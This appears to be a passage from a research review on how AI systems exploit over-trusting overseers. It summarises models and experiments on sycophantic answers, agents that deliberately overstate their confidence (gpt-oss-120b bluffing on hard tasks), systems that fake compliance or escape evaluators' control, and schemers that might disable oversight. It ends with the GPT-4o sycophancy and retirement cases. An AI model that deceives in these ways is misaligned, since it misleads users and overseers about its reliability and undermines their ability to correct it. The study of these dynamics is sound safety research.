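The pass rates in these examples do not depend on what the overseer believes. But many developers train chatbots by showing people two answers to the same question and rewarding the one they prefer, and a system that gains from being chosen may adapt its answers to the person choosing. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) analyse this in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, using a model in which a human evaluator must choose between two systems. One is grounded, meaning that it has the information needed to answer. The other is ungrounded and has to make something up. Both systems know which of them is grounded. The evaluator wants to choose the grounded one, but each system only aims to be chosen.

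She also has some knowledge of her own. Suppose the question is how much a tax cut changed unemployment, and the true answer is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1 percentage points. The evaluator's estimate is +0.2, and she knows it is within 0.5 of the truth, so she can rule out anything below −0.3 or above +0.7. If one system answers +0.6 and the other −0.5, she knows the first is grounded. If they answer +0.6 and +0.1, both answers fit what she knows.

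If the evaluator settled ties by tossing a coin, an ungrounded system would give moderate answers, because an answer near the middle of the range is more likely to fit her estimate. Hörner and Onuchic show that she can remove this advantage by choosing the more extreme answer more often when both fit. Doing so doesn't reduce her chance of choosing the grounded system, because in a tie the two systems are equally likely to be the grounded one.

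In the resulting equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone, the grounded system tells the truth. The ungrounded one gives each answer as often as that answer is true across all questions, so its errors are not biased towards answers the evaluator finds plausible. If she must choose one of the two systems, this is the best equilibrium for her, and she could not do better by having them debate or by committing in advance to a different rule for choosing. If she could reject both systems and commit in advance to a rule for doing so, she could always identify the grounded one, because both systems know which it is.

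In the paper's extensions, the ungrounded system does adapt to the evaluator. If most true answers lie near the middle of the range, the system may stop giving extreme answers. If the evaluator's estimate can be wrong by any amount but is usually close, the system still gives every possible answer but gives moderate ones too often. Hörner and Onuchic describe these safer answers as sycophantic because the evaluator is already inclined to accept them.

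The most important extension for over-trust is the case where the evaluator favours one system from the start. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that system A is the grounded one, and her estimate is always within 0.25 of the truth. She then chooses A whenever its answer fits. If A is ungrounded, it can give only answers in the middle half of the range, and a quarter of them will fit.

Hörner and Onuchic treat the evaluator's 80% as accurate. But the systems know which of them is grounded, so they would behave in the same way if she were wrong. Suppose the true chance is 50%:

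| | Evaluator with no favourite | Evaluator who favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices when A is ungrounded | 11.5% | 25% |
| Wrong choices when A is grounded | 11.5% | 0% |
| Wrong choices overall | 11.5% | 12.5% |

Her favouritism hardly affects her overall accuracy, but every mistake she makes now favours A. An ungrounded A passes more than twice as often as it would with an impartial evaluator. Someone who checked only how often she was right would probably not notice the bias.

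The paper contains no experiments, and its most encouraging result depends on how evaluators settle ties. For example, when the evaluator's estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, one rule that works is for her to choose the most extreme possible answer 83% of the time if both answers fit. Real evaluators may well tend to do the opposite, since people in experiments tended to trust a chatbot more when it agreed with them. The model also has other equilibria, including one where the answers carry no information and she picks at random. A real chatbot in training usually does not know whether its rival has better information.

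An overseer deciding whether to keep a single system has no second answer to compare with the first. In a version of the model with one system and a fixed alternative, a grounded system can still tell the truth in equilibrium, but an ungrounded one in some cases makes extreme claims too often. It takes the risk because an unusual claim that fits what the overseer knows is stronger evidence of expertise.

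### Agents that misstate their confidence

Users often have to decide whether to give an AI agent a task before seeing any answer, and may have only the agent's stated confidence to guide them. People in one experiment mostly failed to notice when an AI's confidence scores were too high. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask when an agent would gain by misstating its confidence on purpose.

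In the version they use for their experiments, a user can do a task herself, which takes effort worth 0.5 and always earns 1. Or she can pay an agent 0.1 to do it, which earns 1 only if the agent succeeds. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. Delegating is therefore worth 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the task herself. She should delegate whenever she thinks the chance of success is above 0.6.

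Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, and it reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, and a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds. Either kind gets its fee even if it fails. Agents also differ in ability, with an able one finding 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%. The user starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and updates them by Bayes' rule. She learns whether the agent succeeds at a task only if she delegates it.

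Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not all report honestly in any equilibrium where the reports matter. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a high report, so an agent could falsely give a high report on a hard task without harming its reputation.

A user may rationally delegate to agents she knows may be bluffing. Suppose half of all agents are honest, half are able, and strategic agents always report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and all 50 produce high reports. Of the 50 hard tasks, 25 go to strategic agents and also produce high reports. Agents succeed at about 62% of the 75 tasks with high reports, so she is right to delegate them. But if only 20% of agents are honest, there are 90 high reports and the success rate is 54%. A user who still believes that half are honest will keep delegating when she would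 do better to do the work herself.

Trust also affects what she learns from a failure. If she thinks it equally likely that the agent is honest or strategic, and able or less able, one failure after a high report lowers her belief in its honesty from 0.5 to about 0.13, and she stops delegating. If she starts at 0.9 for both honesty and ability, the same failure lowers her belief in its honesty only to 0.75, and she carries on. (Both figures assume that strategic agents always bluff.)

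A strategic agent that knows the user's mistaken beliefs can exploit them. If its reputation would survive a failure, it overstates its confidence on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it does so on every hard task only when the first fee matters enough compared with the second, and otherwise on only some of them. An agent may also understate its confidence, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, because she may then treat a report of low confidence as the better sign.

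The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so misjudging its own ability could not explain any misstatement. They ran 4,000 trials, covering 25 combinations of user beliefs and four weightings of the two fees. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

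This is good evidence that the model can work out when bluffing is profitable, but not that it is inclined to bluff. The prompt described it as a strategic agent and instructed it to maximise its fees. The wording also affected how often it bluffed. With four other versions of the prompt covering the same situations, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, compared with 56% with this one.

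The model also bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always have bluffed. This was apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. When asked what it expected to earn, it gave figures implying a 68% chance, on average, that she would delegate after a high report, in cases where she was certain to. It also expected failure to damage its reputation in cases where failure would have made no difference. A model that understood trusting users better would presumably bluff more.

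In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. The researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once as part of the game, for 1,088 pairs of answers:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
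| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model was overconfident before the game, and its overconfidence doubled during it. More of that increase came from worse answers than from higher stated confidence, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The model's stated confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers during the game. That finding holds whatever made the answers worse, and it matters more to a user, who needs the stated confidence to decide which tasks to delegate.

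The researchers also calculated that the bluffing in the first experiment would make a user who believed every report lose, on average, 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who understood how the agent reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover the rest.

If every agent is strategic, the user who takes reports at face value is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. When more than 73% are able, she does better than a user who understands the bluffing but has the wrong beliefs about how many agents are honest and able. Those beliefs lead the second user to reject too many agents that would have served her well. Teaching people that agents exaggerate could therefore leave some of them worse off if nobody also corrects their beliefs about what the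 agents can do.

### When evaluators can check the answers

The three models give their evaluators different abilities to check an AI's work. Chen and colleagues assume perfect checking during tests, so their results cannot be more reliable than the grading. Random grading mistakes need not invalidate those results. If a grader missed bad behaviour at random half the time, an AI that misbehaved in ten tests would pass all ten only about one time in a thousand. But if one kind of bad behaviour always looks good to the grader, more tests will not reveal it.

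In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the evaluator can partly check the systems' answers against her own estimate. She chooses the ungrounded system 33% of the time if her estimate may be off by as much as 1, 21% if it is within 0.5 of the truth, and 5% if it is within 0.1. If she could look up the exact answer, the ungrounded system would still make things up, but she would almost never choose it, and it would hardly matter how she settled ties or which system she had favoured. In the best equilibrium, the grounded system tells the truth however much she knows.

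Checking helps less in the Confidence Game, because a failure does not prove that the agent bluffed. Even if the user could find out how the agent would have done on tasks she kept for herself, the argument against honest reporting would still apply. An agent that she expected to be honest could bluff once and blame the failure on bad luck. To detect bluffing, she would need to compare many reports with their results. An honest agent succeeds at 85% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence. A less able agent that always bluffs succeeds at only 29%, so she would soon notice. But an able agent that always bluffs succeeds at 71%, which is about 14 successes in 20 tasks instead of 17, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

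The tester would be better protected if she could check the work before paying, as a programmer can by running the code. An agent paid only for success would still gain a little by bluffing, because it succeeds at 15% of hard tasks. But if it failed, she would lose only the time spent waiting and the effort of checking.

Checking has these effects only if it is independent of the system. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online grew more confident even in the wrong ones, so such a check may add to over-trust. When checking is optional, whether it happens still depends on the overseer's beliefs. An overseer who believes the chance is 0.99 when it is really 0.8 would turn down a perfect check that cost 0.10, although the check would save her 1.8 on average.

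## Selection: which systems survive biased judges

After a test, an overseer decides only whether to keep or remove that one system. But when many overseers make such decisions, and developers copy or retrain the systems people keep, the decisions also change which kinds of system exist. In the models of screening, a system behaved well or overstated its confidence in order to be chosen, but selection doesn't require this aim. A chatbot that flatters people only because of a quirk in its training will still become common if people are more likely to keep chatbots that flatter them.

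*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems can meet all three. Chatbots differ, people keep some more than others, and developers often build a new version from the old one or train it on answers that users liked.

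### The replication example

Suppose 95% of a population of AI systems are accurate and 5% are flattering. In each round, judges keep 70% of the accurate systems and 80% of the flattering ones, and developers fill the gaps with copies of the survivors. The odds that a randomly chosen system is flattering start at 1 to 19, and each round multiplies them by 0.8/0.7, or 8/7. After *n* rounds,

odds of flattering = (1/19) × (8/7)ⁿ.

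Suppose also that accurate systems are right 90% of the time and flattering ones 70% of the time:

| Round | Flattering systems | Systems the judges keep | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70.5% | 89% |
| 20 | 43% | 74% | 81% |
| 40 | 92% | 79% | 72% |

The approval rate rises while accuracy falls, even though no individual system has changed and no judge has become more biased. A developer who tracked only approval would conclude that its systems were improving.

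Selection can also turn an accurate belief into over-trust. An overseer is right to believe at the start that a system has a 0.95 chance of being accurate. If she never revises that belief, it is too high after one round. The true chance is below 0.9, the threshold for keeping a system in the running example, after six rounds and is 0.57 after 20.

Now suppose some judges check whether a system's answers turned out to be right, and that these judges keep 80% of accurate systems and 60% of flattering ones. The result depends on how many decisions they make:

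| Decisions made by judges who check | Accurate systems kept | Flattering systems kept | Flattering share after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| A quarter | 72.5% | 75% | 17% |
| A third | 73.3% | 73.3% | 5% |
| Half | 75% | 70% | 0.3% |

With these numbers, flattering systems decline once more than a third of cases are decided by checking outcomes, even if the other judges stay as biased as before. Below a third, checking only slows their spread. If all the judges began checking after round 20, the share of flattering systems would drop from 43% to about 4% in ten rounds.

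### Training models to please an audience

Developers can select among a model's answers as well as among whole systems. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected among answers from two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using a different biography for each. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred and discarded the other. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

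The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the product description or the news story. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. These became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. After the second kind of training, for example, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

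Llama's posts were the exception, because disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training. They also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, so pleasing an audience that cannot check the facts does not always make a model less truthful. The audience's preference also does not seem to explain every increase. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% after the first kind of training, but the pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons.

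Most of this evidence depends on simulated people, but El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions from Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, although it covers only one model and one task.

### Better tests and changing tests

*Moloch's Bargain* covers a single stage of training. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) follows simulated populations of models over many generations. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its real value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative real value, so the term doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

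In each generation, models take a test and the higher scorers are more likely to have descendants. Real value has no direct effect on a model's chances. The most important setting is ρ, the correlation between a belief's effect on the score and its real value. In the simplest version,

share of deceptive beliefs at the start = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The deceptive share starts at 25% if the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if ρ is 1. With ρ at 0, selection raised the share to an average of 35%. Final test scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the value of ρ, so an overseer could not have told from the scores whether the test measured anything worthwhile.

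Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive group had the same average effect on scores as the benign one. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group at the start, 32% were deceptive at the end. The real increase was probably smaller, because the neutral group would also have contained beliefs that looked good and did harm.

Adding mutation, which randomly replaced some inherited beliefs with new ones, increased the variation that selection could act on. Under the strongest selection, it raised the average final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered real value, from −0.06 to −0.08.

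Finally, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline that used a fixed test and had no mutation:

| Change | Test score | Real value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | No significant change | −0.060 | Not reported separately |
| Evaluators get better at detecting real value | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, plus mutation | No significant change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

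New tests did harm when evaluators had not become better at recognising real value. Eicher suggests that the tests temporarily disrupted the population. Without new tests, better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered scores, which Eicher calls economically destructive. However, lower scores under more accurate evaluation may only mean that the old scores were too high.

Only the combination of all three changes reduced deception and raised real value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so we cannot tell whether all three were necessary. Mutation may have helped because selection can spread a better belief only if some model already has it.

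### Why mistakes by a shared judge matter

If every copy of a system faces the same judge, one decision can remove them all. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how this affects which behaviour spreads. They imagine a population of copies of one AI agent, each of which must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the rest. Only copies that make the rewarded choice have descendants.

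A single copy does best by always completing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage of such copies would die out the first time the environment rewarded following the rule instead. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

In this model, the most successful lineage breaks a rule exactly as often as judges reward breaking it. For example, if judges mistakenly reward a violation in 5% of generations, that lineage breaks the rule 5% of the time.

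Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns by counting which choices earned rewards. The more it has learned, the longer it takes to retrain. They present this as a way to protect good conduct, but it would protect bad habits too. If judges rewarded an agent for cutting corners in 80 of its first 100 rounds, they would have to reward the opposite 60 times in a row to balance its record. After 800 of 1,000 rounds, it would take 600. An agent that forgets old experience would lose both good and bad habits faster.

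### Helping AI systems after a failure

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to people's decisions about which AI systems to restore after a breakdown. Copies of a model share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy is either aligned, using some of its resources to help people, or self-directed, using all of them to produce more copies. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but if people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, it also makes the lineage more likely to survive a breakdown.

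The fastest-growing lineage contains a mixture of the two. If people provide no rewards in normal times, its aligned share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. Here:

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy spends on helping people.
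- *s* is people's accuracy, which must be above one half. They restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*.
- *k* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of cycles, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and the lineage cannot restore itself. With perfect judgement (*s* = 1), the aligned share is 20%. A lineage with this share loses only 2% of its growth in a normal cycle, while one with no aligned copies would disappear at the first failure. The aligned share falls to about 15% when judgement is 95% accurate, and to about 8% when it is 90% accurate.

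The lowest accuracy at which any alignment survives is

*s*ₘᵢₙ = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *k*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*].

In this example, people must judge correctly about 85.5% of the time to give aligned copies enough of an advantage. If the lineage could restore itself at a little over a fifth of the human rate, even perfect judgement would not be enough. People who choose at random never favour alignment, however much they gain from it. Those gains may let them support more AI systems, but that helps self-directed lineages as much as aligned ones.

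Lo and Zhao assume that people fail to restore aligned copies as often as they mistakenly restore self-directed ones. People who over-trust AI would make mostly the second mistake. By Lo and Zhao's general formula, even if these people restore every aligned copy, alignment disappears if they also restore more than about 17% of the self-directed ones. Restoring that many removes the advantage aligned copies get from being helpful.

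Rewards in normal times can do more than help after rare failures. If *B* is the reward, as a fraction of a self-directed copy's normal growth, then full alignment is best for a lineage whenever

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

At a cost of 10%, the reward must be at least 12.5% if accuracy is 90% and at least 50% if accuracy is 60%. This condition is probably more relevant to commercial AI, because customers pay for products far more often than they rescue them.

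### Who will judge carefully?

Careful judgement takes effort, and other people share the benefits. For example, a hospital that audits its diagnostic tool may cause the vendor to improve it for every hospital, including those that did no audit. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people. Careful judges direct their help with some accuracy above one half, and indiscriminate ones help at random. The careful judges' growth advantage is

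κ*bf* − *t*,

where *t* is the cost of judging carefully, *b* is the benefit people would get if all AI systems were aligned, *f* is the aligned share, and κ is the fraction of the benefit that only careful judges receive. If everyone shares the benefit equally, κ is 0 and careful judges always do worse by *t*. They become rarer until nobody has a reason to build or keep aligned systems.

Even when careful judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, they need company. AI systems respond to the average accuracy of everyone who judges them, so alignment survives only if the share of careful judges is above

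σₘᵢₙ = (2*s*ₘᵢₙ − 1)/(2*s*_T − 1),

where *s*_T is the careful judges' accuracy. In the example above, at least 71% of people must judge carefully if those who do so are never wrong, and 89% if they are right 90% of the time. Below that share, careful judgement has no effect on the AI systems, so it brings no benefit to repay its cost.

People in the model inherit their habits, and careless judges spread by having more descendants, which would take generations. Organisations could reach the same result within a few years by cutting their audit budgets and copying each other's purchasing decisions. They could also avoid it by jointly paying someone to judge on everyone's behalf, which nothing in the model rules out. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex than a model with two types of people.

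They find a similar problem with the ability to manage without AI. Suppose keeping that ability reduces people's growth by 30% in normal times, and AI systems fail in 3% of human generations. Selection then leaves 0.03/0.3, or 10%, of people with the ability. If failures become half as common, the share falls to 5%. In their model, people's power to penalise AI systems depends on this share, so more reliable systems can end up under weaker control.

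### Why stronger penalties can favour apparent compliance

A developer or regulator can also penalise systems that seem to misbehave, for instance by withholding computing power or restricting their use. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system. A self-directed system ignores people's wishes, and a compliant one helps them at a cost *c*. A "display" system incurs a cost *c*_D to look compliant without helping, and an "escape" system incurs a cost *c*_E to spread outside the evaluators' control.

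Evaluators misclassify self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε, and a system they judge to be self-directed loses a fraction π of its copies. Compliant systems therefore suffer some undeserved penalties, while the last two types suffer none. Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty lies between two limits:

*c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε) < π < [min(*c*_D, *c*_E) − *c*]/[ε(1 − *c*)].

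Below the lower limit, a self-directed system does better by accepting the occasional penalty. Above the upper limit, a compliant one loses so much through misclassification that it would do better to fake compliance or escape. If compliance costs 10%, faking it 15% and escaping 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, the limits are about 0.12 and 0.56. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve with no penalty:

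| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

At a penalty of 0.9, almost every system would eventually look compliant without complying. An overseer who took this appearance as proof that her strict policy had worked would over-trust all of them.

With the same costs, no penalty favours real compliance if evaluators are wrong more than 27% of the time. If they are wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, the upper limit on the penalty rises above 1, so even the harshest penalty favours real compliance. There is no upper limit if evaluators never penalise compliant systems by mistake. The limit would rise if faking compliance cost more, perhaps because evaluators began checking results that are hard to fake.

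Compliance produced by penalties may not last after the penalties end. If people then help AI systems at random, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls in every normal cycle. Lo and Zhao calculate that if compliance puts systems at a 5% disadvantage per cycle, this ratio falls to about 8% of its earlier level after 50 cycles.

### The same behaviour from different motives

Selection acts on behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris base their behavioural selection model on this, and use it to try to predict what motives training will produce. They ask which "cognitive patterns", or internal processes that drive an AI's actions, make the AI act in ways that lead training to preserve those patterns.

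Several kinds of pattern fit this description. A fitness-seeker pursues what training selects for, such as high reward or continued influence, for its own sake. A schemer pursues influence only as a means to some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to earn rewards, such as agreeing with users or writing code that passes one particular set of tests.

If judges reward agreeable answers, all three patterns could lead an AI to agree with the judges throughout training, so its record would not reveal which pattern was responsible. The differences might appear only once people gave the AI more authority. A kludge would probably just keep flattering people. A fitness-seeker might interfere with the ratings if it had the chance, and a schemer might try to disable oversight. An overseer who inferred good intentions from good behaviour in training could not tell which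 of these to expect.

A co-author later cautioned that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection and deliberation affect its motives, which might turn out to be their main cause. An AI that reasoned about its aims could end up with better or worse ones than those training selected. Its motives might also change during use, particularly if its copies had memory and could communicate with each other. The co-author still considers the model useful for the short to medium term. Even with this omission, the model gives good reason to doubt that identical behaviour implies identical motives.

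### Deliberate breeding

Boudry and Friederich object that AI development is a poor example of natural selection. Engineers partly understand what they are changing, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors. The process is closer to domestication, in which breeders can select for traits such as docility. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition between AI developers will produce selfish, power-seeking systems. They accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

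This is a strong objection to predictions that AI will evolve a hunger for power, but it is weaker against the argument about over-trust, because a breeder can select only for traits she can detect. In the replication example, flattery spreads even though every decision is deliberate. Boudry himself describes developers, regulators and consumers as pushing AI systems to be obedient and helpful, even to the point of sycophancy, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

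Deliberate selection does make mistakes easier to reverse. A developer that recognises flattery as a fault can retrain its model at once, without waiting for better systems to outnumber it. Boudry argues that laboratories already retrain models that deceive. But if they catch only the obvious deception, what remains will be harder to detect.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that many people besides the original developer shape AI systems. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that uses its model may select for engagement. Boudry replies that having many selectors with different preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same direction, just as dog breeders have produced many different breeds. This is persuasive where preferences differ, but if most people prefer being told they are right, adding more selectors will not cancel out that preference.

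### Markets that reward accuracy

Markets can also select against inaccurate systems. When a firm drops a coding agent that writes broken software, it helps accurate agents spread. In the replication example, flattery stops spreading if checked outcomes decide at least a third of cases, and the share may well be higher in many business uses of AI. Boudry and Friederich argue more generally that fierce competition need not produce dangerous traits, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy.

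The comparison with aviation is encouraging but limited, because plane crashes are public and investigators look for their causes, while many AI errors stay hidden. We should therefore expect selection to favour accuracy in tasks where people can check the AI's answers and flattery in tasks where they can't. A general-purpose chatbot is used for both kinds of task, and its success at the ones people can check may help it spread despite its faults in the others.

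### Models without data

None of these models has been fitted to data on real AI systems. The rates of 70% and 80% in the replication example are invented. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more inclined to return to a flattering model, which is close to the 14% advantage in the example, but this was an inclination people stated after one experiment, not a measured rate of survival. The length of a round is also uncertain. If a round is a new product release, 40 rounds could take many years. If it is a choice between answers during training, a developer can complete thousands in a single training run.

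Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They have no record of failures from which to estimate *p*, so they tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves and received no rewards in normal times. Some alignment survived in 7.9% of the combinations, and in 48.5% when they assumed much more accurate judges and left the other ranges unchanged. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not real-world probabilities, but they suggest that the model's results are highly sensitive to how well people judge.

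The mixture of aligned and self-directed copies also depends on the assumption that copies act independently. If all copies of a model did the same thing in each cycle, the best lineage would usually be either fully aligned or fully self-directed. Copies of a commercial chatbot probably act neither identically nor fully independently, since they share training but respond to different users.

To test whether selection is entrenching flattering systems, a researcher would need records of which versions a developer kept, how users rated each version, and how accurately each answered questions with known answers. If ratings predicted survival better than accuracy did, and versions with high ratings and poor accuracy became more common, that would be direct evidence of the process in the replication example. If accuracy predicted survival just as well after controlling for ratings, the example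 would be a poor guide to that developer's products.

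## Two cases: GPT-4o and the Post Office's Horizon system

We can apply the counterfactual test to two well-documented cases. In the first, users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, a chatbot model it had just removed. In the second, the British Post Office spent about twenty years defending Horizon, an accounting system whose figures it used to accuse the people who ran its branches of losing or stealing money.

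### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

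Before the release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process to check this, and it went with the users' ratings. By the Sunday after the release it could see this had been a mistake, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

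The counterfactual test is easy to apply to this part of the case. OpenAI released the update because of a mistaken belief about how it behaved, and removed it when that belief changed. Reverting was easy because the old version still existed and users had had only a few days to get used to the new one. The increase in flattery was also blatant, and a smaller one might have lasted much longer.

OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later find out they got bad advice, but people who never find out have no reason to become less satisfied.

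### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no notice period. Existing conversations switched to the nearest version of GPT-5. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the change meant users would not have to pick a model for each task. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call its models.

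Users protested at once. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that subscribers to the Plus plan could have GPT-4o back, and that the company would watch how much they used it when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August the model was available to all paying users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work. He also said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

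Much of GPT-4o's earlier use may have had little to do with users' beliefs about it, because it was the default model for most people. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Altman on the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After GPT-5 launched and began choosing the model automatically, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. After August, anyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had chosen it.

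On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice after Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more of the warmth and creative ability that people had missed. The 0.1% probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among those with access to it, since it seems to count free users, who could not choose it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

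Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access through the API. OpenAI has since allowed more time, giving users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3 in May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked whether it showed any of ten kinds of attachment or dependence. About 27% showed emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a friend, about 13% showed dependence on it for work, and 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten categories.

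These percentages are rough. One appendix puts 33% of posts in a single attachment category, treating the model as more than a tool, which is impossible if only 27% showed any attachment. The appendix that defines the categories lists one-sided emotional bonding under work dependence, but the main text counts it as attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. So the study is evidence about the people who campaigned, but not about how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

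Some of the campaigners mourned GPT-4o as a companion. One had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others had built their work around it. A creative professional described it as a business partner and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Several people found GPT-5 less creative.

Lai also tested whether being forced to switch turned private grievances into demands for rights. Lai used a computer to search the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or having a say. Demands for rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Most of this difference came from the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed"; 52% of them also demanded rights. Among 41 posts that complained about lost choice in milder terms, 15% demanded rights, the same as among posts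 that didn't mention lost choice. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

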